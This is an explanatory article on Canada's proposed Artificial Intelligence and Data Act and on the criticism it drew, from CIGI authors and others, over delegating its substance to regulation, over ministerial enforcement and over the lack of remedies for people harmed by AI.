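# CIGI's critique of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

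## What the bill proposed and who CIGI is

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian law on the design, development and use of artificial intelligence by private businesses. It was Part 3 of Bill C-27, which the federal government introduced in June 2022 and which lapsed in January 2025. Its critics included three researchers who wrote for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. Between them, they argued that the act left its substance to rules the government would write later, gave one minister too much power and offered no remedy to people harmed by AI.

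### Three acts in one bill

François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, introduced Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, in the House of Commons on 16 June 2022. The Government of Canada's news release, *New laws to strengthen Canadians’ privacy protection and trust* (2022), presented the bill as both a privacy reform and a set of new AI rules. The Digital Charter was a list of ten principles, with no legal force, that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) had published in 2019. ISED also drafted AIDA and would have administered it.

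Two of the three acts dealt with privacy. Part 1 of the bill, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, would have replaced the privacy rules that had governed Canadian businesses since 2000. It would have let the federal Privacy Commissioner issue orders and recommend penalties, and let individuals sue in some circumstances. Part 2 would have set up a tribunal to impose those penalties and hear appeals from the commissioner's decisions. According to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), both parts reworked an earlier privacy bill, C-11, which died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021.

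AIDA had no counterpart in that earlier bill. The law firm BLG (2022) observed that no province or territory had yet tabled a bill on private-sector AI, and that the European Union was the only major market to have formally introduced one before Canada.

### What AIDA required of businesses

AIDA had 41 sections when the minister introduced it. It covered AI only in the course of international or interprovincial trade, which the constitution lets the federal Parliament regulate. It did not apply to federal government institutions. It also exempted any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the defence minister, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment, the country's signals intelligence agency. Regulations could have extended that exemption to other federal or provincial departments and agencies.

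Two definitions determined which dangers the bill covered. "Harm" meant that an individual suffered physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss. "Biased output" meant a decision, recommendation, prediction or piece of content that disadvantaged a person, without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race, sex or disability. Output meant to reduce a group's existing disadvantage did not count as biased.

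Most of the duties applied only to "high-impact" systems, and the bill left the cabinet to set the criteria for these later by regulation. The law firm Blakes therefore described AIDA's obligations as applying to "yet-to-be-defined" systems.

A company that developed software to rank job applicants and sold it to employers across Canada, for example, would be "responsible" for the system under the act as its developer. It would first have to check the software against the criteria in the regulations (section 7). If the software did not meet them, the company would have little to do beyond recording its reasons. If the software did meet them, the company would have to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output (section 8), such as ranking women below equally qualified men. It would then have to monitor whether the measures worked and whether users complied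 with them (section 9), and keep general records of all this (section 10).

The remaining duties concerned disclosure. Anyone who made a high-impact system available, or managed its operation, had to publish a plain-language description of it on a public website (section 11). The description had to cover the system's intended or actual use, the kinds of content, decisions, recommendations or predictions it produced, and the measures for mitigating its risks. Those responsible for the system also had to notify the minister as soon as feasible if its use caused, or was likely to cause, material harm (section 12). Charland and colleagues describe no duty in these sections to notify the injured person.

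Another duty applied whether or not a system was high-impact. A business that processed anonymized data or made it available in the course of AI work had to establish measures for how it anonymized the data and how it then used or managed it (section 6).

### The minister, the commissioner and the penalties

AIDA placed enforcement with a minister whom the cabinet would designate. The minister's powers rose in steps, each with its own trigger:

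| Order the minister could make | Condition |
|---|---|
| Hand over the records a business had to keep | Available for any regulated AI activity; further records where the minister had reasonable grounds to believe a high-impact system could cause harm or biased output |
| Conduct an audit, or hire an independent auditor, at the business's own cost | Reasonable grounds to believe the business had broken sections 6 to 12 or an order for records |
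| Carry out specified measures | A matter that the audit report raised |
| Stop using a high-impact system or making it available | Reasonable grounds to believe the system created a serious risk of imminent harm |

The minister could also order a business to publish information about its compliance, but not confidential business information. Once the minister filed a copy of an order in the Federal Court, the order became enforceable as if the court had made it. The minister could publicize contraventions, and could pass information to other regulators, such as the Privacy Commissioner, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that a business had broken a law they enforced.

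According to Charland and colleagues, the bill allowed the minister to designate a senior official as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner and to delegate to that official any of the minister's powers under the main part of the act except the power to make regulations. Unlike the Privacy Commissioner, this commissioner would have had only the powers the minister chose to delegate. The minister could also appoint analysts to help with enforcement and a committee to give advice.

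AIDA had two sets of offences. A business committed the first kind by breaking any of the duties in sections 6 to 12, by obstructing the minister or an auditor, or by giving them false or misleading information. It could escape conviction by proving that it had exercised due diligence. The second kind was graver and did not depend on a system's being high-impact. It covered three acts:

- possessing or using personal information to build or run an AI system while knowing or believing that it came from a crime;
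- making a system available without lawful excuse, knowing that it was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or substantial damage to property, or being reckless about that likelihood, where the system then caused such harm;
- making a system available with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss to an individual, where it caused that loss.

Prosecutors could have proceeded by indictment, the route for more serious cases, or by summary conviction, which is simpler and carries lower maximum penalties.

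| | Breach of duties, obstruction or false information | General offences |
|---|---|---|
| Organization, on indictment | The greater of $10 million and 3% of gross global revenue | The greater of $25 million and 5% of gross global revenue |
| Organization, on summary conviction | The greater of $5 million and 2% | The greater of $20 million and 4% |
| Individual, on indictment | A fine at the court's discretion | A fine at the court's discretion, up to five years less a day in prison, or both |
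| Individual, on summary conviction | Up to $50,000 | Up to $100,000, up to two years less a day in prison, or both |

These fines are maximums, and for large companies the percentage of revenue would have set the limit. A firm with global revenue of $1 billion would have faced a fine of up to $30 million for breaching its duties and up to $50 million for a general offence. All of these fines required a criminal prosecution. AIDA also allowed for administrative monetary penalties, which a regulator can impose without a prosecution to secure compliance rather than to punish. The bill set no amounts for these penalties. It left the cabinet to decide by regulation which breaches would attract a penalty, how large it would be and what factors would determine it.

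### Framework laws and how Canada makes regulations

AIDA was a framework law, a statute that sets general duties and powers and leaves most of the detail to later regulations. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, which ISED issued to explain the bill, similarly called the framework "the first step towards a new regulatory system". Framework laws are common in Canada, particularly where the rules are technical or need frequent revision. A large part of the dispute was whether AIDA left too much to regulations, and the answer depends on how making a regulation differs from making a statute.

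A statute begins as a bill and goes through three readings in the House of Commons. After the second reading, a committee hears witnesses and reviews the text clause by clause, and opposition members can propose amendments and force votes on them. The bill then goes through similar stages in the Senate. It becomes law when it receives royal assent, and changing its wording after that requires another bill.

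Regulations are also binding law, but members of Parliament do not vote on each one. Officials in the responsible department draft the text with government lawyers and analyze its likely costs and benefits. The government then normally publishes the draft in Part I of the *Canada Gazette*, its official journal, and invites comments, usually for at least 30 days. The department considers the comments and may revise the draft. The Governor in Council, in practice the cabinet, gives final approval, and the finished regulation appears in Part II of the *Gazette*. A cabinet directive generally requires departments to publish drafts for comment, but ministers can grant exemptions.

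Parliament is involved mostly after a regulation is made. A joint committee of the House and Senate reviews whether regulations are lawful and properly drafted, but not whether the policy behind them is wise, and it can start a procedure to revoke one. A member who thinks the cabinet has defined a category too narrowly can object in public but cannot propose an amendment to the definition, as they could if it were a clause in a bill.

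AIDA split the power to make regulations between the minister and the cabinet. The minister alone could regulate the keeping of records, the timing and manner of publishing system descriptions, notices of material harm and the publication of information under a ministerial order. The cabinet could regulate everything else under the main part of the act, including the criteria for a high-impact system. It would also have chosen the date or dates on which AIDA took effect, so royal assent alone would not have put any duty into force. According to an estimate in Policy Options, a Canadian public policy magazine, the measures and rules would take at least two years to establish after adoption. The government intended to consult and publish draft regulations during that time.

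### CIGI and its articles on the bill

CIGI describes itself as an independent, non-partisan think tank on international governance. Besides AI, it covers trade, finance, security and Canadian foreign policy, and it publishes research papers, essay series and short opinion articles. On Think Tanks' directory entry *Centre for International Governance Innovation* listed a staff of 50 in 2025, led by Paul Samson.

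Jim Balsillie founded CIGI when he was co-chief executive of Research In Motion, the company behind the BlackBerry phone. CSaP's *Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI)*, a profile by a science policy centre at the University of Cambridge, dates the founding to 2001, as CIGI does. On Think Tanks gives 2002 and lists Mike Lazaridis, who ran Research In Motion with Balsillie, as a second founder. The Cambridge profile also records support from the governments of Canada and Ontario, so the federal government, which sponsored AIDA, has also supported the institute that criticized the bill. EPIC's *Jim Balsillie*, a biography from an American privacy organization, lists him as chair of the boards of both CIGI and the Council of Canadian Innovators, a business group for technology companies.

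CIGI publishes signed opinion articles, many by outside academics, which are not statements by the institute. Its publications carry a notice to this effect. The notice in *Situating Canada in a Changing World*, an essay series on foreign policy, states that the authors' opinions "do not necessarily reflect the views of" the centre or its board. CIGI would present an institutional position in another form, such as a brief to a parliamentary committee in its own name. Others in the debate did not always make this distinction. A commentary from the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, an Ottawa think tank, listed "the Centre for International Governance" itself in a "growing chorus of voices" against the bill.

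The first of the articles on AIDA, *AI Regulation Should Not Be a Blank Cheque for Government*, appeared in April 2023, the month the bill went to the House of Commons industry committee for study. In it, Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau (2023) objected to the power the bill gave the executive. Maroussia Lévesque was then an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard University's institute that studies the internet and society. Florian Martin-Bariteau held a research chair in technology and society at the University of Ottawa and, as his colleague Michael Geist notes, directed its Centre for Law, Technology and Society.

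The second article, published on 9 November 2023, was by Anna Artyushina, whom the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge lists as a research fellow in data governance at York University in Toronto. When it appeared, the minister had outlined changes to AIDA but had not sent the committee their text, which followed on 28 November. A third article, Stevenson and da Mota's *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, looked back on the bill in 2026, after it died. It questioned whether AIDA had been the right approach for Canada at all, and urged the government to coordinate its existing rules before writing new ones.

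## How much the law left to later regulations

The "blank cheque" in the title of the April 2023 CIGI article was the power to make regulations. Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau pointed out that AIDA used terms that implied obligations, above all "high-impact system", without defining them. The government would have to define them by regulation, with only limited democratic oversight. Until it did, neither the companies that build AI systems nor the people affected by those systems could be certain of their rights and duties. Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau concluded that AIDA was an incomplete legal framework that would neither promote a responsible industry nor protect citizens from harmful systems. They also objected that the minister who wrote the rules would enforce them, and thought that this much discretion undermined the bill's legitimacy.

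The bill defined a high-impact system as one that met the criteria for high-impact systems set in regulations. Green Party MP Elizabeth May quoted this definition in the House of Commons on 7 March 2023. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, she called it a tautology and asked, "When will we know what the bill means?"

Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, called the bill "almost a regulatory blank cheque" in *Regulating AI in Canada* (*Canadian Bar Review*, 2023). She found that the cabinet would also decide how a company should assess its own system and mitigate and monitor risks, when harm was "material" and who was qualified to audit. For the administrative penalties, it would classify breaches as minor, serious or very serious and decide how appeals would work.

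Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer who became one of the bill's most persistent critics, went further, writing that it left "all of the obligations with respect to AI systems" to future regulations (Sookman, 2023). This slightly overstates the case, because the bill itself specified most of what a company had to publish about a high-impact system, and its three general offences, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm, did not need regulations to define them.

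### A hiring tool under the tabled bill

The example of the company that sells software for ranking job applicants shows what the Act itself settled and what it left to regulations. The table uses the bill's wording as introduced, which *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) sets out alongside the later changes.

| Question for the company | What the bill settled | What it left open |
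|---|---|---|
| Is the tool high-impact? | The company must assess this itself | The criteria, and how to carry out the assessment |
| What counts as biased output? | Adverse differentiation, direct or indirect and without justification, on a ground such as sex or race | What counts as a justification |
| What must the company do about bias? | Identify, assess and mitigate the risk, then monitor whether the measures work | Which tests to run, how often, and how large a disparity is acceptable |
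| What must it publish? | The tool's intended use, its types of output and the mitigation measures | When and how to publish, and any further information |
| When must it notify the minister? | As soon as feasible, if use of the tool causes or is likely to cause material harm | What makes harm "material" |
| What could a breach cost? | Maximum fines on prosecution | Everything about administrative penalties except their purpose |

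Suppose a company's hiring software marks applicants down for gaps in their employment and so ranks women below men with similar skills. The bill covered indirect differentiation, so the company could not defend itself by showing that the software never used an applicant's sex. It could argue that the difference was justified because continuous experience predicts performance, but the bill contained no test for judging that argument.

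ISED offered some guidance in its companion document of March 2023, explaining that differentiation could be justified if real-world factors made it unavoidable. It gave the example of lending, where income is relevant to credit decisions even though it often correlates with race and gender, but a system that amplified the correlation would not be justified. A company's lawyers could reason from that example to employment gaps, but neither their reasoning nor ISED's would have bound a court.

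The first row of the table matters most because most of the other duties depended on its answer. Here too the company could make an informed guess. ISED listed systems that screen people for jobs or credit as "of interest" to the government, and cited a multinational company's résumé-screening system that discriminated against women. A rejected applicant could make the same guess but could not find the answer in the bill.

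Sookman told the industry committee that companies knew how large the fines could be, "but we have no idea what the regulations will require" (quoted in Insurance Business' *Privacy lawyer says Canada's proposed AI law is "fundamentally flawed"*). ISED planned to bring the act into force only after making the first regulations, which would have kept companies from being fined under unwritten rules, but the bill did not require that order. The uncertainty would still have made it hard for companies to plan. Members of Parliament had a more basic difficulty, since they had to vote on the fines without knowing what conduct would lead to them.

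### The case for leaving out the detail

In a brief dated 6 November 2023, *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology*, Gillian Hadfield defended the bill's structure, calling it "a sound decision" to leave most of the detail to regulations (Hadfield, 2023). Hadfield directed an institute on technology and society at the University of Toronto and sat on the government's AI advisory council. Her main reason was speed, since the cabinet can amend a regulation without going back to Parliament. AIDA had by then been before Parliament for nearly a year and a half. Regulations can also be more technical, because expert agencies can help write them.

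The bill's history supports the point about speed. When it was tabled in June 2022, it had no separate rules for general-purpose systems, such as chatbots, which are designed for many uses. By November 2023, the minister was asking the committee to add several sections on them. Under the original text, the cabinet could have dealt with many of these systems by writing criteria for "high-impact" that covered them, without waiting for Parliament to pass an amendment.

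Hadfield also doubted that legislators would pick the right targets. She argued that a list of sectors tends to reflect whatever has been in the news, citing the European Union's draft list of high-risk uses, which included credit scoring but omitted housing. Such a list can also include harmless tools, since software that manages a clinic's appointments belongs to health care just as software that makes treatment decisions does, but only the second is likely to have a high impact. She wanted the law to classify systems by how much impact they have, whatever the sector.

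ISED gave similar reasons in the companion document. Defining "high-impact" by regulation would allow more precision, make it easier to match foreign rules and let the government update the criteria as the technology changed. It also promised that the public would have a say, and set out a timetable:

- six months of consultation on what the regulations should contain;
- twelve months of drafting;
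- three months of consultation on the draft;
- three months before the first regulations took effect.

That made two years from royal assent, so AIDA would have taken effect no earlier than 2025. The opening consultation would have covered which systems should count as high-impact, which technical standards to use and how to design the penalties. People would then have had 60 days to comment on the published draft, twice the usual minimum. These two rounds of comment, one of them before any drafting began, were a substantial offer to people worried about democratic oversight.

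Sookman (2023), in *AIDA Companion Document Overview and Questions*, dismissed the companion document as an "information and marketing document" that did not answer the fundamental criticisms. Its promises were weaker than a clause in the bill because a later minister could have shortened the consultation or dropped the opening round without breaking the act.

Rachel Curran of Meta, one of the companies AIDA would have regulated, told the committee that the original bill, without some of the minister's proposed amendments, was "quite good and quite workable", according to openparliament.ca. Her remark suggests that a large company could accept having terms left to later regulations, though Meta had its own reasons to prefer the original text. The amendments would have classed the ranking and moderation of social media posts as high-impact, and Curran said she worried that Canada would move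 out of line with other countries. A company with fewer lawyers might have found it harder to wait two years for the regulations.

### Whether regulations would have been agile

The preamble to Bill C-27 called for "an agile regulatory framework", and Hadfield used the same adjective for regulations. The word comes from software development, where it means working in short cycles and responding to change instead of following a fixed plan. Scassa argued that AIDA's drafters had misapplied it. In her view, a regulator is agile when it runs "sandboxes" in which companies test products under supervision, measures the effects of its rules and adjusts them. Moving norms from a statute into regulations does not, she argued, provide that agility. She cited a World Economic Forum report on agile regulation for the point that a more rigid framework need not be a barrier to agility.

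This weakens Hadfield's argument but does not refute it. Regulations are easier to amend than statutes, but that does not ensure that a government will act promptly. Scassa cited Canada's 2010 anti-spam law, which included a right for individuals to sue. Twelve years later that right was still not in effect because, she wrote, the government had not drafted the necessary regulations. She saw a risk that parts of AIDA would be delayed in the same way.

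Hadfield also warned in her brief that the two-year timetable would "largely" undo the benefits of a flexible statute, and that later updates might be just as slow. She proposed two remedies. The first was "safe harbours", temporary guidelines that would protect companies from liability if they followed them. For instance, the seller of a hiring tool might qualify by showing that the software was equally accurate for men and women. The second was a market of private regulators, which the government would license and which would compete to supervise AI companies against targets the government set. Neither remedy was in the bill, so she was partly defending an improved version of AIDA's structure.

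Scassa's analysis also suggests that regulations do not necessarily escape democratic control. She expected some of AIDA's regulations to adopt technical standards, which committees of companies, officials and other interested groups develop by consensus. That process can come close to public consultation. But she noted that the members of the Digital Governance Council, one of the Canadian bodies involved, were mostly large private companies, and she doubted that civil society was represented. The public's say in the hiring-tool rules would have depended on choices the government had not yet made.

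Hadfield and the CIGI authors were largely discussing different periods. Hadfield compared how quickly the government could revise rules once they existed, while Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau objected that Parliament would pass the law before any of those rules existed. A regulation can be easier to update and still not exist when legislators vote, so Hadfield did not answer their objection. The prediction about speed was never tested, because AIDA died "without producing a single enforceable rule", as Stevenson and da Mota put it.

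### The list of high-impact classes

The government conceded part of the criticism in late 2023. The request that the minister, Champagne, had heard most consistently from both stakeholders and parliamentarians was for more clarity, he told the committee in his letter of 28 November. The amendments he enclosed, which also dealt with enforcement and general-purpose systems, replaced the circular definition with a schedule to the act. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably fall within one of seven classes:

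- employment decisions, including recruitment, hiring, pay, promotion and termination;
- decisions on whether to provide a service to someone, at what cost and with what priority;
- the use of biometric information to identify people, except to authenticate them with their consent, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind;
- the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms;
- health care and emergency services, except medical devices;
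- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people who appear before them;
- assistance to police and other peace officers in enforcing the law.

This settled the most important question in the table, whether the hiring tool was high-impact. It was, and both the company and a rejected applicant could have learned that by reading the act.

The company's duties changed less. Under the amended section 10, it would have had to meet up to eight requirements before releasing the tool, including assessing foreseeable adverse impacts, mitigating the risk of bias, building in features for human oversight and preparing a manual. This list gave the company more detail than the original bill had. But seven of the eight requirements depended on regulations, either directly or through another section, and one of the seven was to take "all measures prescribed by regulation". Only the duty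 to test the mitigation measures did not mention regulations. The amendments still left open how large a gap between men and women the company could tolerate.

The cabinet could also add, change or delete a class on the list by regulation, after considering the risk and severity of adverse impacts, the circumstances of the people affected and whether another law already dealt with the use adequately. A later cabinet could therefore have removed hiring from the list without a vote in Parliament. ISED pointed out in its guide to the amendments that other safety statutes, such as the Transportation of Dangerous Goods Act, worked in a similar way.

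Business critics wanted a narrower list of classes. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that leaving the classes to later regulations would discourage companies from adopting AI. It wanted the act itself to set out a much more precise set of uses, with regulations only adding to it. Sookman (2023), in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0*, objected that the classes were vague and broader than their European counterparts, and that they did not require a system to pose a risk of harm. Hadfield had already criticized the sector-based approach on similar grounds, based on the minister's October outline. ISED answered that duties would scale with risk, so a low-risk tool within a class would need little mitigation. That is a reasonable way to treat the clinic's appointment software, but regulations would again have set the details of the scaling.

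The concession therefore addressed most of the objection about which systems the law covered, but little of the objection about what the law required of them.

### Delegation with and without limits

Few of these critics objected to delegation itself. Sookman warned the committee about "fiat by regulation", according to IT World Canada, but he also recommended a British private member's bill that let a minister regulate AI. According to Tech Newsday's *Proposed Canadian AI law ‘fundamentally flawed,’ Parliament told*, he praised the bill for requiring Parliament to approve the regulations and for setting out principles that they had to follow, such as safety and transparency. A witness from Google made a more modest suggestion in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the definition of "high-impact" should include factors such as the severity and probability of harm and the scale of use, to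 guide regulators while leaving them some flexibility. CIPPIC, an internet law clinic at the University of Ottawa, also asked for clearer definitions in the act in its June 2023 report, *Planned Obsolescence*. It warned that without changes the law would be out of date "from day one" compared with those of other countries.

This narrower objection is harder to answer than a general complaint about framework laws, because ISED had already written much of what the bill left out. Its companion document listed seven factors for deciding whether a system was high-impact, including the severity of potential harm and whether people could realistically opt out. It also listed eight principles to guide the duties, including human oversight, fairness and robustness. If the original bill had contained these factors and principles, the cabinet could still have written and revised the technical rules,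 and anyone could have compared those rules with a standard that Parliament had approved. The need for flexibility explains why the bill did not specify technical details such as a statistical test for hiring software, but not why it omitted the principles that such a test should serve.

The November amendments left somewhat less to regulations. They made human oversight and robustness headings in the act and required the cabinet to weigh stated factors before changing the list of classes. But this requirement was a weak limit, since the cabinet could have considered every factor and still decided either way. The amendments also gave Parliament no vote on the regulations.

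Hadfield herself did not want to leave everything to the cabinet. AIDA defined harm as harm to individuals, and she urged Parliament to add systemic harms, such as instability in financial markets when trading algorithms interact. She acknowledged that future regulations might cover these, but thought the risks serious enough to belong in the act itself. She and the bill's critics agreed that Parliament should decide which dangers the law addressed, but they differed over how to identify a high-impact system. Hadfield preferred a test based on the degree of impact to a fixed list. Someone has to apply such a test case by case, and under the tabled bill that would have been the company first and then the minister.

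## Who would enforce the law and what remedy people would have

Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau called the minister the "de facto judge, jury and executioner" because AIDA let the minister both write rules and enforce them. They thought this should worry companies as much as the public. They argued that companies needed independent regulators "insulated from the political whims of the government of the day", and that Canadians needed regulators with enough resources, expertise and independence to supervise the industry properly.

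Their phrase describes the minister's orders better than it does the fines. The bill provided no appeal against these orders, so a company that objected would have had to seek judicial review, in which the Federal Court examines whether a decision was lawful and reasonable. The large fines, however, would have required a conviction in court. For administrative penalties, the bill left even the choice of who would decide them to regulations. Under the text that Austin and colleagues reproduce, those regulations could have let the minister designate the people who ran the scheme.

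### Promoting and policing the same industry

ISED's work includes helping Canadian businesses grow, and the Government of Canada linked this work to enforcement when it announced the bill. It said in its news release that the minister would oversee AIDA to help align Canadian standards for trade in AI with international ones, "supporting international market access for Canadian businesses".

Critics feared that these two jobs would conflict. If an audit found that a Canadian company's hiring software ranked women below equally qualified men, the minister would have to decide whether to order expensive changes while the minister's department was trying to attract AI investment. Even if the minister decided fairly, rejected applicants would have reason to doubt it. In its guide to the November amendments, ISED acknowledged that some stakeholders saw a conflict of interest. According to Fasken's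 *Bill C-27* (2023), a law firm's bulletin, the loose definition of the commissioner's role added to the concern.

Enforcement by a minister's department is not unusual in Canada. Health Canada, for instance, regulates medical devices, and ISED's guide praised its assessments as rigorous. But Health Canada's main purpose is to protect health, whereas ISED would have had to weigh enforcement against its economic work. Champagne saw no conflict between the two, telling the industry committee that passing AIDA would make Canadian AI "synonymous with safe AI around the world". That reputation may help the industry as a whole, since customers may prefer products they trust, but an order to withdraw a product still costs the company that sells it.

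The Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, and McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy proposed taking the commissioner out of the department. Their *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023) recommended a commissioner independent of the minister, "ideally through a parliamentary appointment", with sufficient resources. Canada already has a model for this in the Privacy Commissioner, whose appointment both houses of Parliament must approve.

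### The amendments of autumn 2023

Champagne announced changes to AIDA when he appeared before the committee on 26 September 2023. As the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023) records, he promised five:

- a list of classes of high-impact systems;
- separate duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT;
- a clearer division of duties between companies that develop AI and companies that use it;
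- a stronger and clearer role for the commissioner;
- closer alignment with the European Union and other advanced economies.

Brian Masse, a New Democratic Party member, interrupted to ask whether the committee had amendments in front of it or only ideas. Champagne replied that he was describing the direction of the changes and that the amendments would come when the committee went through the bill clause by clause.

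The committee did not want to wait that long. On 28 September it ordered the production of the amendments Champagne had discussed, and on 3 October he sent a letter describing them. A motion at the 17 October meeting, recorded on the committee's *INDU Committee Meeting* page, contrasted his description with the amendments the committee had ordered. The committee then asked for the text of the privacy amendments, which he sent on 20 October, but agreed to wait for the AIDA text until its hearings turned to AIDA. He sent that text on 28 November, nine weeks after he first announced the changes.

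The November text moved most of the investigative powers from the minister to the commissioner:

| Power | Bill as introduced | November text |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents from a company | Minister | Commissioner |
| Audit a company | Minister could order the company to conduct or pay for an audit | Commissioner could also conduct the audit |
| Share information with other regulators | Minister | Commissioner |
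| Order a company to correct a breach | Minister | Minister |
| Order a company to stop using a dangerous system | Minister | Minister |
| Publicize a breach | Minister | Minister |
| Make regulations | Cabinet and minister | Cabinet and minister |

During an audit, the commissioner could enter business premises, copy data and test AI systems. The minister could request an audit, but the commissioner had to refuse, giving written reasons, unless there were reasonable grounds to believe the company had broken the rules or was likely to. This gave companies some protection against politically motivated investigations. The commissioner also had to publish an annual report on enforcement. According to ISED, the changes would let the commissioner carry out key functions independently while the minister kept the power to order remedies.

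The commissioner's independence would have been limited, because the commissioner would still have been an ISED official chosen by the minister, with neither a fixed term nor protection against dismissal in the text. If the minister designated no commissioner, the minister would exercise the commissioner's powers. The amendments also let the minister order a company, after an audit, to shut down a system that could not be made to comply with the act, even if the system posed no imminent danger. The amendments therefore answered part of Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau's objection, because the minister would no longer control investigations but would still decide what happened after them.

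Sookman agreed that the amendments did nothing to make the commissioner independent of ISED, but he favoured a different solution, a "hub and spoke" model in which existing regulators would handle AI in their own fields. Health Canada would continue to regulate medical devices, the financial regulators would supervise banks, and the Canadian Human Rights Commission would deal with discrimination. He saw no basis for believing ISED had the knowledge or staff to regulate so many uses of AI, and thought the money would be better spent building expertise in the existing bodies. ISED used the word "hub" for the commissioner, who would exchange information with other regulators and could arrange to assist them. The November text gave those regulators no new powers over AI, so it did not create the model Sookman wanted.

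### New duties and their cost

The original bill made anyone who designed, developed, supplied or ran a high-impact system "responsible" for it. Developers complained that they might have to answer for what happened after a customer took over the system. The November text therefore gave different duties to companies at each stage.

Suppose one company trains a model for use in hiring software, a second builds the model into a product and sells it, and an employer runs the product. The first company would have had to set up measures for its training data and the risk of bias, and supply a "model card" describing the model. The seller would have had to meet the section 10 requirements before releasing the product. The employer would have had to have people oversee the software, publish a description of how it was used and let users give feedback. If the employer had reason to believe the seller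 had skipped a step, it would have had to make sure the step was completed.

General-purpose systems would have had separate requirements. Before releasing a chatbot, for example, a company would have had to assess its foreseeable uses, mitigate the risks and test whether the mitigation worked. It would also have had to make its best efforts to ensure that people could identify the chatbot's output as AI-generated, either unaided or with free software. In an October bulletin, Fasken had described this last duty as the responsibility of whoever managed the system. The November text placed it first on the company releasing the system, and the operator would have had to act only if there were reasonable grounds to believe the company had not complied.

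Sookman complained that the amendments would "impose many new regulatory requirements never even hinted at" in the original bill. He argued that the rules on models could burden individual researchers and open-source developers, and that the rules on general-purpose systems applied no matter how small the risk. By contrast, the European Union planned to reserve its heaviest duties for general-purpose models that posed "systemic" risks, initially those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

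His complaint about general-purpose systems is the stronger of the two. The November text set no minimum size or level of risk for these systems, although it allowed regulations to treat categories of system differently and required the commissioner to consider the size of a business. The rules on models were narrower than he suggests in his broader warnings, since they applied only to models that someone made available to be incorporated into a high-impact system. A researcher who published a model for other purposes would have had a good argument that the rules did not apply.

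### Whether companies would police themselves

In her CIGI article of 9 November 2023, *Proposed Changes to Canada's Bill C-27 Do Little to Mitigate AI Harms*, Anna Artyushina welcomed parts of the minister's outline of the amendments but argued that AI vendors would still regulate themselves and that people harmed by their products lacked adequate redress. She wrote 19 days before the text of the amendments appeared, so that text is a fair test of how well her objections held.

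Walsh (2023), a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reported that the government had already said in its outline that it would drop the section requiring companies to assess whether their own systems were high-impact. In practice, a company would still have had to compare its product with the new list of classes. But under the November text, the commissioner could demand the company's assessment and had to tell the company in writing, with reasons, whether the assessment was correct.

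For general-purpose systems, the text also required a qualified third party to assess, before release, whether the company had met its other duties. Regulations would have set the assessor's qualifications. This was a real departure from self-policing, even though the company would have arranged the assessment itself and the text did not require it to send the result to the commissioner.

The text did not require an independent assessment for high-impact systems. The seller of the hiring software would itself have assessed the risk of bias, chosen the remedy and tested whether it worked. The same was true of facial recognition software for the police, unless it also counted as a general-purpose system. A chatbot would therefore have needed an independent assessment before release, while software that helped police identify a suspect might not have. This is hard to justify, since the government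 had singled out the high-impact classes because of their possible effects on people.

The commissioner's audits were the main safeguard against careless or dishonest self-assessment, but an audit required reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. The commissioner could look for those grounds in a company's "accountability framework", which described its staff's responsibilities and its policies on risk and data. The commissioner could demand this document without suspecting a breach. Reports of serious harm and information from other regulators could also have led to an audit. A biased hiring tool might still have gone undetected, because the company's written policies could be sound and a rejected applicant would rarely know how the tool had ranked the others. Artyushina's objection therefore held for most high-impact systems, though the text partly addressed it for general-purpose ones.

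### What an injured person could do

Her objection about redress was almost entirely correct. Neither version of AIDA gave an injured person a right to complain to the commissioner, sue the company under the act or receive compensation. A prosecution could have ended in a large fine, but the act did not direct any of that money to the victim.

Two of the new duties came close to a remedy. Operators of high-impact systems had to let "users" give feedback, but the user of hiring software is arguably the recruiter, and the text did not require anyone to act on the feedback. Operators also had to investigate if they suspected that a system had caused serious harm. If it had, they had to report to the commissioner and stop running the system until they fixed the problem. This could have prevented further harm but offered nothing to the person already hurt. ISED gave death and bodily harm as examples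 of serious harm, so losing a job opportunity probably would not have counted.

The privacy part of the same bill, C-27, let injured people complain to the Privacy Commissioner and, unlike the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, gave them a limited right to sue. Amendments that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) drafted in October would have let a person sue even after a company settled with the commissioner, if the settlement did not compensate that person for their loss.

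Some people harmed by AI could have used the privacy part. The Privacy Commissioner told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2023) that this part would apply when AI systems processed personal information. A person whose data a company had misused to train a model might have had a claim. But a system can handle personal data lawfully and still discriminate, and the victim would then have had to rely on human rights law. The November amendments might have helped indirectly by making it easier for the commissioner to pass information to the Canadian Human Rights Commission. The commissioner would have needed grounds to believe only that the information might be relevant to enforcing human rights law, rather than that a company had broken it.

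A right to sue would not have solved every problem. The Dais and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy warned that people might not know that a biometric system had assessed them, or might lack the money to challenge it. They also noted that some harms are visible only across a population. For example, a woman rejected after hiring software ranked her low could not tell from that result alone whether the software treated women worse than men. She would have needed a regulator to test the software and a way to request the test.

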